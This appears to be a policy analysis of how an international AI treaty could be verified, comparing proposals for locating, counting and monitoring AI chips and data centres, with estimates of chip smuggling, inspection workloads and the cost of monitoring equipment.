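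A treaty could give the operator a fixed number of days to explain where the missing chips went, listing their serial numbers, and let inspectors visit the repair shop or warehouse it named. If the chips were still missing, inspectors could recount the whole site and ask for a challenge inspection, which is a visit to an undeclared place that another party suspects. Baker and colleagues suggest that the parties could presume a state guilty of a violation if it refuses to cooperate, as they can in nuclear non-proliferation. This would stop a state from gaining by obstruction, but it would also penalise a state that refuses in order to protect a legitimate secret.

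The published plans give more detail on how to find discrepancies than on how to decide what they mean. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, an essay on the AI Futures Project's scenario, objects that the plan describes in detail how governments would see all compute use but not how they would reach decisions. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, adds that even a supposedly trustless agreement requires the parties to trust the first declarations, the inspectors, the rules of evidence and whoever settles disputes. Both criticisms apply to most proposals in this field. If a sensor shows that 800 chips are missing, the governments must still agree on whether that justifies switching off a data centre that cost billions of dollars.

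### Four designs compared

MIRI's draft would bring nearly all chips into monitored facilities. Large data centres would stay where they are and keep their private owners. Small groups of chips might have to move into larger buildings, and their owners would use them remotely, as cloud customers do now. MIRI thinks governments could locate the large sites in days or weeks. To find the rest, they would use sales records, the police and interviews with data-centre technicians. International inspectors would oversee the search.

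Moving the chips would take longer, because their owners would need somewhere else with enough power to run them. At the average IT power per H100e in Epoch's database, a million H100e would need about 950 megawatts, almost as much as Amazon's New Carlisle campus has.

Plan A also gathers the chips into approved buildings, but for a different purpose. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, published it as a scenario in July 2026, and *AI 2040* describes it as a recommendation, not a prediction. In the scenario, the United States and China act together to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

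Scott Alexander, who contributed some of the writing but is not listed as an author, explains the mechanism in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). The two governments would jointly control the supply of new chips, locate the existing ones, and move them to licensed data centres, or "whitesites", which each side's auditors could inspect. Companies would keep training models there, under a ceiling on capabilities that both countries would raise together. Monitors would therefore have to distinguish permitted training from forbidden training, which is harder than enforcing MIRI's near-total ban on large runs.

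Alexander reports that the group expects to track down 98.5 per cent of existing chips, and concludes that at least 98.5 per cent of China's would be in whitesites. The group's own estimate, quoted in a reader's comment under the AI Futures Project post *Additional research for Plan A*, does not support that conclusion. The group estimates that if China began diverting chips a year before the deal, it could acquire between 0.1 and 1.4 per cent of the *world's* AI compute without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation. The range is an 80 per cent interval and assumes that both sides are competent. At the upper end, 98.6 per cent of the world's compute would be accounted for, which is close to Alexander's figure. But if China has a tenth of the world total, as it roughly does now, 1.4 per cent of the world's compute is 14 per cent of China's. The post says that many members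 of the team had different intuitions and that they remain substantially uncertain.

In their Oxford report, Harack and colleagues propose installing narrow-purpose monitoring hardware in existing data centres, so the chips would not have to move, and building a separate data centre that both sides have verified. The monitored sites could send evidence to this shared centre, whose computers would check it and release only the result. Inspectors would get that result without seeing the host's models or having to trust its computers. Both sides would have to trust the shared centre, though, so each would need to examine its chips, software and construction closely. Harack and colleagues judge that nobody could verify rules on data-centre computations today, but that states could do so after five years of serious effort. They deliberately make pessimistic assumptions, including that armies and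 intelligence agencies will use AI for their most secret work.

Baker and colleagues offer a set of options in place of a single scheme. They describe six layers of verification:

- security features built into AI chips
- network taps
- sensors that measure quantities such as power use
- programmes for whistleblowers
- interviews with staff
- national intelligence

In their view, each layer could verify compliance by itself once fully developed, so a cheater would have to get past all of them. If three layers each had a 30 per cent chance of missing a violation, and their failures were independent, all three would miss it less than 3 per cent of the time. In an authoritarian state the failures might not be independent, since the same security service could frighten whistleblowers and coach staff before interviews.

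The layers that rely on people could start soonest. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes ready to implement, although how well these work depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are. Baker and colleagues expect that states could get around the hardware layers until research has advanced substantially. Their paper covers only the use of thousands of chips for months, so its scheme would not catch the smallest groups of chips in MIRI's draft.

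If an agreement took effect in 2027, only MIRI's approach could provide strong assurance from the start, because any chips that inspectors could not vouch for would be switched off. Losing the use of those chips would also make it the most expensive approach for owners. The other designs depend on unfinished equipment. Alexander says Plan A's monitoring technology would take one to two years, but Friedman reports that the plan's own assessment lists core work on physical inspection, reliable reporting and large-scale monitoring as not started or not on track. It would be sensible to begin with inspectors, cameras and meters, keep some chips off or under tight restrictions, and relax the restrictions as the new equipment is shown to work.

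### What concentration saves the inspectors

The table compares two ways of housing 10 million AI chips. It assumes that one inspector can open ten racks a day and works 200 days a year in the field. Travelling, studying the plans and installing cameras take 30 inspector-days at a large site and 10 at a small one.

| | 100 large sites | 5,000 small sites |
|---|---|---|
| Chips per site | 100,000 | 2,000 |
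| Racks opened per site | 300 of 1,400 | all 28 |
| Inspector-days per site | 60 | 13 |
| Total inspector-days | 6,000 | 65,000 |
| Inspectors to visit every site once a year | 30 | 325 |

The small sites take 11 times as much work as the large ones, mostly because each site needs ten days of preparation. Sampling also takes less work per rack at large sites, since a sample of 300 racks is enough whether a site has 1,400 racks or 14,000. Permanent inspectors would widen the gap. Keeping one person on duty around the clock at each site takes about five staff, so the large sites would need 500 people and the small ones 25,000.

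Random visits could narrow the gap. Inspecting a tenth of the small sites each year would need 6,500 inspector-days, about as many as inspecting all the large ones. A secret project spread over 20 small sites would have an 88 per cent chance of being visited at least once that year, compared with 10 per cent for a project at a single site. Random inspection would therefore work well against a very large run split across many sites, but poorly when one small site is enough to break the limit.

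The real number of sites probably lies between the two cases. Epoch has listed 99 sites, and the compute it has not located could fill several hundred more. A treaty covering all of these would need a substantial inspectorate, though a far smaller one than 5,000 sites would require.

Concentrated ownership also saves work, because each of the five hyperscalers can use one reporting system for all its sites. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* says that Plan A would require such buyers to register with the government, accept inspections and ask permission before reselling chips. Chip factories would also have to register and accept inspections. Scott Alexander likens this to ordinary food regulation. The comparison is fair for the paperwork, but inspectors under a treaty could report to a rival power, which food inspectors don't usually do.

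Few governments would have to agree at the start, since the United States and China host most of the compute. But this concentration also makes each refusal matter more. If the US government closed Colossus 2 to foreign inspectors on security grounds, they would be unable to check about 4 per cent of the world's running compute.

### Military and commercial secrets

A government might well refuse inspections, since an inspector who can see enough to rule out forbidden training may also learn military and commercial secrets. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) warn in *Verification methods for international AI agreements* that states may see on-site inspections as intrusive and a threat to their sovereignty. The workshop report *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector* stresses that great powers have formidable hacking abilities and that any monitoring device inside a data centre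 could give them another way in.

One remedy is to limit how fast data can leave the building. A checking computer limited to one kilobit per second would take about 200 years to leak the parameters of Llama 3.1, but less than half a minute to leak a page of text describing a new training method. The limit protects the model much better than the ideas behind it, so the parties would also have to restrict what the computer can send, ideally to a plain pass or fail.

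The working draft would divide the job between simple devices and powerful computers. The simple devices, which each side could examine thoroughly, would record and compare the evidence. The powerful computers would repeat the work and stay cut off from the outside. Baker and colleagues would also have both sides vet the network taps and sensors, and would exclude small-scale computing from the system.

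MIRI would adjust its methods to the sensitivity of each site. That makes inspections easier for a military to accept, but a cheating government would also know where to put a forbidden project. Harack and colleagues recommend keeping AI infrastructure away from sensitive places where possible. This could work for new campuses, though armies are unlikely to move their existing computers for a treaty.

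Negotiators might instead ration inspections, as they tried in 1963, when the Soviet Union offered three a year and the United States wanted seven. Suppose one country has 50 suspicious buildings and one of them contains a secret cluster. Three random inspections a year would have a 6 per cent chance of finding it, and seven would have a 14 per cent chance. If inspectors visited different buildings each year and the owner didn't move the chips, the chances would rise to 30 and 70 per cent over five years. Good intelligence about where to look would improve the odds under either quota. It would also help the host, because inspectors would need to enter fewer innocent buildings.

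MIRI cites the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty, which left out underground tests because they were hard to detect, as a precedent for introducing its rules in stages. Data centres with more than 100,000 H100e might have to be declared and monitored within 10 days, and those with more than 10,000 in the 30 days after that. Smaller groups of chips would follow as the search improved. MIRI also notes that waiting would give states more time to hide chips before their deadline.

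## What could lie outside the declared sites

Inspectors can recount a declared site as often as they like without learning anything about chips that never arrived there. To estimate how many chips are elsewhere, the parties would use chip accounting:

$$\text{unaccounted chips} = \text{produced} - \text{declared} - \text{retired or destroyed}.$$

The first number would come from factories and chip designers, the second from the states' declarations, and the third from owners and recyclers. Besides any hidden chips, the result would include errors in all three sets of records, broken chips that nobody reported, and chips on their way to a customer. At the end of 2025, between a fifth and two fifths of all the AI compute ever sold may not have been running yet. Unless states also had to declare chips in transit and storage, the first calculation could show a gap of 4 to 8 million H100e even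 if nobody had cheated.

### How small errors add up

Epoch AI counted 20.2 million H100e running in March 2026. Plan A expects to miss 1.5 per cent of the world's chips, which would be about 300,000 H100e. The largest AI site in the world had that many in June 2025, up from 100,000 in September 2024. If only 1 per cent were missed, that would still be about 200,000 H100e, which could finish a run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in about 72 days at 40 per cent utilisation.

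Measurement errors can easily be larger than the gap the monitor is looking for. If the errors in the three numbers are independent, the typical error in the result is

$$\sigma_{\text{gap}} = \sqrt{\sigma_{\text{produced}}^2 + \sigma_{\text{declared}}^2 + \sigma_{\text{retired}}^2}.$$

Suppose factories have made 20.2 million H100e, states declare 19 million, and owners have retired 1 million, which leaves 200,000 unaccounted for. The table shows the error in that figure under three sets of assumptions about the evidence, each of which includes declarations accurate to 0.5 per cent.

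| Evidence | Error in production | Error in declarations | Error in retirements | Error in the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public sales estimates | 1,000,000 | 95,000 | 200,000 | 1,020,000 |
| Factory records | 100,000 | 95,000 | 200,000 | 240,000 |
| Factory records and witnessed destruction | 100,000 | 95,000 | 20,000 | 140,000 |

The first row assumes that public estimates of production are accurate to 5 per cent, about the size of the double-counting mistake that Epoch AI corrected in April 2026. With an error of a million, a gap of 200,000 means almost nothing. Factory records greatly reduce the error, and the weakest records are then those of retired chips. Even in the last row, a gap of 200,000 would justify questions but would not prove cheating. The errors may not be independent. If one government falsified several sets of records, the errors in the second row could add up to almost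 400,000.

Tracking serial numbers would help inspectors more than improving the totals. If factories and owners both list every chip by serial number, inspectors can match the lists to see which chips are missing and who had them last. But this works only for chips on the factory's list, and the first recorded owner may not be the real one. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* reports an allegation that Huawei used front companies to obtain more than 2 million chips from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC. In such a case, the factory's records would show how many chips it had made, but not who ended up with them.

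A monitor's accounting has to become more accurate as total sales grow. If factories have sold about 50 million H100e by the end of 2026, the monitor would have to reduce its error to 0.4 per cent to keep the unexplained amount at 200,000.

### What smuggling shows about present tracking

The best evidence of how well anyone tracks AI chips today comes from the US restrictions on selling advanced chips to China, which began in October 2022. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate is about 3 per cent of the world's AI compute and a third of China's.

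Epoch estimated this in two ways. One starts with indictments and press investigations from 2024 and 2025, which allege that about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100e, were diverted or went missing. Epoch reduces that number because some allegations may be false and some chips may never have reached China, then raises it to account for undetected smuggling. The median estimate is about 530,000 H100e.

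The scaling depends on a guess that journalists and investigators detect about a quarter of all diverted chips. Epoch based this guess partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, and considers anything from 10 to 80 per cent plausible. For the same proven cases, a detection rate of 10 per cent implies eight times as much smuggling as a rate of 80 per cent.

The other calculation starts with sellers inside China, where trading in these chips is legal. It multiplies the number of sellers in 2024, between 38 and 150, by the number of chips each sells in a year, between about 200 and 12,000. Epoch then adds roughly a fifth for buyers who arrange their own imports, and gets a median of 700,000 H100e. The two results agree fairly well, but their ranges are so wide that some agreement was almost certain. Epoch averages them, which makes the combined range narrower than either,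 but this narrowing is reasonable only if the two estimates' errors are largely independent.

Earlier estimates were somewhat lower. CNAS (2025) searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for banned chips, which implied a stock of around 100,000 H100s in December 2024, though CNAS called these data patchy and probably unreliable. It used several kinds of evidence to estimate that smugglers brought about 140,000 chips into China during 2024, with a range of 20,000 to 800,000. A ChinaTalk analyst extended that work to 2025 and estimated a cumulative total of 452,000 H100e. The agreement among the three groups is weaker evidence than three independent estimates would be, because ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure and Epoch AI modelled its resale calculation on CNAS's.

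The dispute over Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, shows how hard it can be to account for chips. Bloomberg found that Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs by November 2025, while Nvidia had catalogued about 86,000 at the company's sites. The difference of 50,000 chips, equivalent to about 111,000 H100e, is the second-largest case on Epoch's list. But Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, says his company "counted every one" of Megaspeed's GPUs, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*, and Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. The customer was known, customs had records, and Nvidia had sent its own people to check, yet the public still can't tell whether 50,000 chips are missing. If none are missing, the alleged total falls by almost 40 per cent.

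Unlike export controls, a treaty could oblige the Chinese government to help find these chips, but American negotiators would still have trouble checking what it reported. By Epoch's figures, China had legally bought or made about 1.2 million H100e by the end of 2025, and had between 1.5 and 2.8 million including smuggled chips. The width of that range matters more for verification than its midpoint, because a declaration of 1.5 million could be complete or could leave out up to 1.3 million.

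### Finding a site that nobody declared

If some chips are unaccounted for, the parties will want to look for them. Wasil and colleagues describe five methods a country can use without the suspected country's permission: satellites and other remote sensing, energy monitoring, customs data, financial intelligence, and whistleblowers. Other fields have long used all of them. The International Atomic Energy Agency, for example, uses satellite images to check what states report about their nuclear activities and to decide where to send inspectors.

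Satellites have already proved useful for studying large AI sites. Epoch AI used them to estimate the capacity of Huawei's Horinger campus without entering it. But the sites in Epoch's database were not secret, and Epoch usually started from published information, so its record doesn't show how well it would find a site nobody had written about. Wasil and colleagues also consider infrared imaging promising because chips give off so much heat. The idea is sensible, but they don't test it on AI sites.

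Small sites are much harder to pick out. Five thousand H100s need about 6 megawatts, which Scher and Thiergart compare to the electricity use of 5,500 American homes. Colossus 2 has 200 times as much IT power. Scher and Thiergart therefore doubt that power data would reveal sites of this size, and Wasil and colleagues think that coarse energy measurements may detect only large violations. Scher and Thiergart also think a state could probably keep such a site secret, but this is a judgement, and they cite no case in which a government tried.

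Even an imperfect search could be useful against a project with many sites. Suppose a country has 1,000 ordinary data centres of a suspicious size and 20 hidden AI sites. Analysts screen all of them using images and power data, and flag 80 per cent of the hidden sites and 5 per cent of the ordinary ones. Their list would have about 66 buildings, including 16 hidden sites. If the treaty allows seven inspections a year and inspectors choose from the list at random, they have an 87 per cent chance of finding at least one hidden site. If the country has only one hidden site, their chance of finding it is about 11 per cent. These accuracy rates are invented, and research to measure the real ones would be worth funding.

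Epoch AI found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch considers the $3.2 billion difference consistent with smuggling. At the prices in the largest alleged smuggling case, that sum would buy roughly 180,000 H100e. But trade statistics often disagree for innocent reasons, and the totals don't show which companies received the servers or where they installed them.

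Individual documents give names but cover far less. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit research group, found that Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips for $1.7 million between July 2025 and January 2026. It also identified 50 shipments over three years, worth about $13.4 million, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China. These shipments equal less than 0.5 per cent of the Malaysian gap. C4ADS thinks its findings almost certainly understate the total because it counted only chips that the documents named.

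Whistleblowers could help detect sites of any size, because every site needs staff. If each person who knows about a secret project has a 1 per cent chance of reporting it in a given year, independently of the others, a project known to 200 people has an 87 per cent chance of being exposed that year, and one known to 20 has an 18 per cent chance. Fear or loyalty could make the reporting rate far lower in some countries.

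Financial rewards may make insiders more likely to report violations. Wasil and colleagues point to the American securities regulator, which pays informants 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties that result from their reports. In 2016, three people's reports about misuse of customer funds led to a $415 million settlement with Merrill Lynch, and the three later shared $83 million. The US Senate passed a bill in May 2026 that would offer the same percentages for reports of illegal chip exports, according to *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*. The bill would also require the Commerce Department to open a formal investigation of any credible report within 60 days. Such rewards are suited to exposing smuggling by companies, which can pay fines. They would help less against a government that runs a secret project, since no outside regulator could fine it or protect the informant from it.

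National intelligence agencies could combine all this with intercepted messages and human sources. It is impossible to judge from public evidence how well that would work on AI sites, and an agency that finds something may not want to reveal to the other parties how it knows.

### Tracking chips instead of buildings

Because small sites are so hard to find, Scher and Thiergart would have a treaty mainly track chips, starting at the factory. A monitor that knows where every chip went doesn't have to guess which of many similar buildings contains a cluster.

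They also argue that a search for buildings would mostly find data centres that aren't used for AI. They cite estimates that about 500 data centres worldwide had more than 10 megawatts of capacity in 2023, and that AI used less than a fifth of all data-centre electricity in 2024. Inspectors would spend much of their time in buildings with no AI chips, and some of those buildings hold classified government networks. Both figures predate most recent construction, so AI's share is probably higher now, but a treaty that covered every medium-sized data centre would still include many that have nothing to do with AI.

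The remaining argument is that chip production is concentrated. Fewer than 20 factories make the chips that matter, and only a few companies can run such factories. Monitoring these known plants would be much less work than searching a country for 6-megawatt sites. It would also give inspectors the serial numbers of new chips before anyone could divert them.

The plan's main weakness is its late start. Nobody has tracked most existing chips from the factory, and tracking that began in January 2027 would miss about 50 million H100e that companies had already sold. If sales kept growing 2.5-fold a year, the untracked chips would make up 40 per cent of all compute ever sold after one year and 16 per cent after two. Their share would fall quickly, but their number would fall only as they wore out or inspectors found them. A treaty that capped chip production would also prevent most of this fall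 in share, so the untracked chips would remain a large part of the total.

Scher and Thiergart recognised the problem in 2024 and wanted governments to act at once, for instance by tracking H100 resales throughout 2025. They also suggested tax incentives for universities and small companies that moved their chips into large data centres. The smuggling estimates suggest how many chips were diverted in the meantime.

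Production may also spread to more factories. China has strong reasons to make its own chips, and an undeclared factory would undermine the whole count. For the next few years, though, output looks limited. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4 per cent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps only 1 per cent in 2028 if it can't get foreign memory chips. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times China's entire usable 2028 supply of high-bandwidth memory (the fast memory that AI chips need), Epoch AI calculates that it would produce only about 11 per cent as much as Nvidia. A small percentage can still be a dangerous amount. If Nvidia sells 20 million H100e in a year, 4 per cent of that is 800,000.

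A chip register also needs a definition of an AI chip. Scher and Thiergart use the one in American export controls, which depends mainly on performance and on whether a company markets the chip for data centres. The US government has already had to revise those criteria. If a treaty's definition left out a slightly slower chip, a country could buy large numbers of it without adding to its declared total.

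Large sites remain the easiest place to start, since outsiders have already located many of them and their owners can't plausibly deny that they exist. Counting the chips there would give the register its first reliable entries. Scher and Thiergart accept this, and recommend monitoring construction as well as chips. They differ from advocates of a site-based treaty mainly over what to rely on when a government is determined to cheat. They are probably right about that case, because even a complete list of large buildings can leave out a dangerous number of chips.

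### Location checks on chips already sold

Software might make it possible to register some of the older chips without visiting each one. The usual method is to time a chip's reply to a trusted server. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports that researchers have demonstrated this on H100s, using the chips' existing ability to prove their identity. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, estimates that a software-only scheme would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years.

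Critics doubt that location verification would work against a serious opponent. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy & Law's *Congress Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* argues that location technologies can be brittle and that nobody has tested them at scale. The objection is stronger for a treaty than for export controls, because a government with a large intelligence service is more likely than a smuggling ring to have the skill to fake a chip's responses.

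A successful demonstration on a few chips also doesn't show how inspectors would handle millions of them. If a register covered 10 million chips and 5 per cent failed each year, almost 1,400 would stop responding every day, and inspectors would have to distinguish those from any that someone had moved. IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* recommends using the network check as a first alarm, followed by video or a visit when something looks wrong. It also notes that the check reveals little while chips are in shipping or storage, where much of the world's compute is at any time.

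Nvidia already sells a tool with some of these functions, Fleet Intelligence, which it introduced in December 2025. Customers install the software on their servers, and it reports to a cloud service run by Nvidia. According to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026), it works on the H100's generation and the two that followed, but only the two newer generations get its cryptographic proof of identity. On 30 November 2026 Nvidia made it compulsory for non-US "neoclouds", companies that specialise in renting out AI chips.

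TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that the tool covers more than 100,000 GPUs. By Huang's count, Nvidia had sold about 7 million chips of the two main generations by October 2025, so 100,000 is less than 1.5 per cent of them, and a smaller share of all it has sold to date. Nvidia has announced no deadline for the new requirement and no penalties for ignoring it. TecnoAndroid points out that a chip's location doesn't show who is using it, because a customer can rent it from another country.

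Congress may soon require some form of tracking. The Chip Security Act would direct the Commerce Department to require a way to verify that exported AI chips have not gone to countries such as China. In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the requirements untested and possibly unworkable. But Representative Bill Foster, a sponsor of the bill, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's staff had privately assured him that the company could comply (Infobae, *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear*, 2026). Foster added that they never put this assurance in writing, and Nvidia has not confirmed his account.

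By early December, the leaders of the relevant committees had agreed to put the bill into the annual defence act, which Congress has passed every year for decades. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that the bill had changed little in the final negotiations, though both houses still had to vote on the whole package.

The version in Representative Huizenga's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), offered in June, would let companies comply through regular audits at the customer's site, statements from a reliable American operator that all its chips are accounted for, or network location checks. The Commerce Department would have a year to write the rules and could keep a record of each exported chip's location and user. The bill doesn't direct the department to require a "kill switch" that would disable a diverted chip, or any change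 to the hardware.

The bill would be of limited use for a treaty because it exempts chips inside the United States, where 72 per cent of the AI compute sold since 2022 has ended up. It would also not cover chips Huawei makes for Chinese customers, and it would cover chips already abroad only if someone exported or transferred them again. Most of what it could eventually cover is in third countries, which have about 18 per cent of the world's compute. China would have no reason to accept a register that only the Commerce Department controlled and that left out most American chips. The bill could still provide practical experience with tracking large numbers of chips, and show how often they stop responding and how many of the missing ones inspectors find.

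Foster plans to propose a stricter law in 2027, under which an advanced chip would have to verify a licence before connecting. A government could then stop an unlicensed chip from working, in addition to locating it. Parties to a treaty would first have to agree on who issued the licences, because the issuer could also switch off another country's data centres.

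## What monitoring equipment costs beside new data centres

AI data centres cost so much that even expensive monitoring equipment could be a small part of the total. Epoch AI puts their capital cost at $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power, with $26 billion for servers and network equipment and $12 billion for land, buildings and utilities. A site with 100 megawatts of IT power therefore costs about $3.8 billion. If the sites Epoch hasn't located are like the ones it has, the AI chips running worldwide need about 34 gigawatts, and their sites would cost about $1.3 trillion to build.

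Epoch uses the same cost per watt for every chip type and year, because the price of AI chips per watt has hardly changed. For announcements that give total facility power, it uses a lower figure, typically $30 billion per gigawatt. The cost of a particular site also depends on the discount its owner negotiated, local wages and tax breaks.

### Equipment with a published price

A full monitoring system would need cameras and seals, power sensors, network taps, secure enclosures for servers, a trusted cluster for re-running samples of the work, and inspectors. Detailed public prices exist only for the taps, which copy the data passing through a cable. *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* (Cankaya, 2026) gives prices for the parts of taps that inspectors could install at several places in a data centre.

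Monitoring equipment is cheapest where the cables leave the building. Cankaya estimates that a site with 200,000 chips of the H100's generation exchanges about 600 gigabits per second with the outside world when it serves a language model. To be safe, the calculation allows for 100 times as much traffic. Monitoring that much would take about 150 FPGAs (chips whose circuits engineers can configure after manufacture) at $5,000 each, and 300 transceivers, which convert between electrical signals and light, at $450 each. The total is $885,000, or about 0.01 per cent of Epoch's $9.3 billion estimate for the cost of Colossus 1.

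Taps on the network between the chips and their storage have to handle far more data. Cankaya estimates the cost of these taps for a group of 256 chips, which itself costs about $12 million including its share of the building. The listed parts cost $35,000 to $60,000 per group, or 0.3 to 0.5 per cent of the group's cost. If the existing cables are hard to tap, new transceivers add about $40,000. An appendix to Cankaya's post gives 0.6 to 0.75 per cent for the taps without these transceivers, but the listed prices add up to that much only if the transceivers are included.

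The links between groups of chips carry too much data to record, up to about 200 terabits per second for each group. Cankaya proposes putting a splitter on every fibre to divert a little of the light. An optical switch would then connect one randomly chosen fibre at a time to an FPGA, so the operator couldn't predict which traffic the FPGA would sample. Sampling one part in 10,000 of the traffic this way costs about $25,000 per group, or 0.2 per cent. Tapping links closer to the individual chips could raise the cost to 1.5 per cent.

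| Item | Published estimate | Cost per chip |
|---|---|---|
| Taps on links leaving the site | $885,000 for 200,000 chips | $4 |
| Taps on the storage network | $35,000 to $100,000 for 256 chips | $140 to $390 |
| Taps between groups of chips | $25,000 for 256 chips | $100 |
| Cameras and seals | None | Unknown |
| Power sensors | None | Unknown |
| Secure enclosures | None | Unknown |
| Trusted cluster | None | Unknown |
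| Inspectors | None | Unknown |

The taps together cost about $240 to $490 per chip, or 0.5 to 1 per cent of the price of the data centre. Tapping the links closest to the chips would raise the upper end to about $1,100. These prices are for parts and exclude installation and the work of convincing two rival governments that the finished devices are safe.

The calculation also relies on Nvidia's older server designs. In newer racks, 72 chips exchange most of their data over copper wires, which inspectors can't tap with a simple splitter. Google's TPUs are even harder to tap, because their optical links send light both ways along a single fibre and have little signal to spare. A Google cluster can link more than 9,000 TPUs this way, which Cankaya considers enough for a frontier training run without any data passing through a tap outside the cluster. Google owns about a quarter of the world's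 AI compute, so the cost of monitoring inside clusters is not yet known for a large part of the total.

For cameras and seals, which are ordinary products, the table lacks the number a treaty would require. If each rack of 72 chips needed $2,000 worth, they would add about $28 per chip. Power sensors and secure enclosures can't have a firm price yet because, according to Baker and colleagues, researchers still have to design them or identify existing products that are good enough. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) adds that protection would have to withstand physical attack, possibly by a state, and treats its cost as an open question.

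A trusted cluster would cost about as much per chip as any other data centre, plus the cost of securing it. Its size depends on how much of a site's work inspectors re-run on it. If they re-ran 1 per cent, they would need roughly 1 per cent as many chips as the site, at a cost of $380 million for each gigawatt they monitored. Re-running a fixed number of random samples would cost much less. Cryptographic proofs could in theory replace some of this hardware with software, but Ammann and Dalrymple's *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware Based Verification* calls that approach "egregiously expensive" for AI.

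### The cost as a share of a new data centre

With so many prices missing, the best way to judge the total is to ask how much the equipment could cost before it mattered. Its share of the capital cost is

$$\text{share} = \frac{\text{equipment cost per chip} \times \text{chips per gigawatt}}{\$38\text{ billion}}.$$

Some of Nvidia's Blackwell chips draw 1,200 watts each. Multiplying by Epoch's overhead factor of 1.74 gives about 2,090 watts per chip, so a gigawatt of IT power supports about 480,000 chips. At an assumed $500 per chip, monitoring equipment costs $240 million per gigawatt, or 0.6 per cent of the total cost. The table repeats the calculation for a much cheaper and a much more expensive system. All three prices are illustrative.

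| Equipment cost per chip | Cost per gigawatt | Share of capital cost | 100-megawatt site | 34 gigawatts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | $48 million | 0.13% | $4.8 million | $1.6 billion |
| $500 | $240 million | 0.6% | $24 million | $8 billion |
| $5,000 | $2.4 billion | 6.3% | $240 million | $82 billion |

One hundred dollars per chip might pay for cameras, meters and taps on the outside links. Five hundred dollars would roughly cover Cankaya's taps and little else. A system could cost $5,000 per chip if every server needed a tamper-proof enclosure and its own secure processor, though no published estimate confirms or rules this out. Cankaya wants the total below 5 per cent of the cost of the monitored hardware, and ideally below 1 per cent. If a chip's full share of a site costs about $79,000, those limits are close to $4,000 and $800 per chip.

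The type of chip makes some difference. A gigawatt of IT power can run about 700,000 H100s, so with those chips, equipment at $500 per chip would cost 0.9 per cent of the total instead of 0.6. An error in Epoch's capital cost matters less than an error in the equipment price. If the true capital cost were a third higher or lower than $38 billion, the 0.6 per cent would become 0.5 or 0.9 per cent, whereas the highest of the three equipment prices is 50 times the lowest.

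Supporters of Plan A expect costs in the lower part of this range. The summary accompanying 80,000 Hours' July 2026 interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, puts the initial hardware at "single-digit billions" of dollars and the addition to each new data centre at "maybe 0.1–1%", which by the formula is about $80 to $790 per chip. At $500 per chip, equipping the world's 34 gigawatts would also cost single-digit billions. Scott Alexander guesses in Astral Codex Ten that all of Plan A's chip regulations would raise chip prices by "a few percent". He notes that the price of a given amount of computing power falls by 30 per cent a year, so a 3 per cent increase would set buyers back by about a month.

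The 80,000 Hours summary also assumes that about 99 per cent of AI compute is in large sites that states can declare. Outsiders have located only about two fifths of AI compute in such sites. Small sites cost more per chip to monitor because some costs are fixed. The illustration below assumes that each site needs one 72-chip rack for re-running work, at the usual $79,000 per chip, and five staff, at $200,000 a year each, to keep one inspector present around the clock.

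| | 100,000-chip site | 2,000-chip site |
|---|---|---|
| Capital cost of the site | $7.9 billion | $158 million |
| One 72-chip rack | 0.07% | 3.6% |
| Five staff, per year | 0.01% | 0.6% |

Small sites could share a cluster and do without permanent inspectors. Permanent inspectors at 5,000 small sites would cost $5 billion a year, compared with $100 million at 100 large sites with the same total number of chips.

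### Existing sites and new ones

Adding monitoring equipment to a running site can cost far more than building it into a new one. Cankaya estimates that transceivers suitable for taps add about 0.1 per cent to a data centre's cost if the owner specifies them when ordering, but about 1 per cent if the owner has to replace unsuitable ones later. If every site in the world needed replacements, they would cost about $13 billion, compared with $1.3 billion if the owners had planned for them. Many sites already have suitable transceivers on at least some links, so the true difference is smaller.

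The retrofit is a one-off cost, but the cost of equipping new sites recurs for as long as construction continues. If the world's AI compute doubles every seven months, it will quadruple in 14 months, and three quarters of it will then be new. Recent chip sales imply slower growth, with compute doubling every nine months. At that rate, about two thirds would be new after 14 months.

Equipment costs depend more on the number of chips and the power they use than on how fast they compute. New chips do about 1.6 times as much work per watt as those of a year earlier. If that continues, quadrupling compute in 14 months would take only about 2.3 times as much power, raising the total from 34 to about 78 gigawatts. New sites would then hold 56 per cent of the power capacity and still account for most of the equipment bill.

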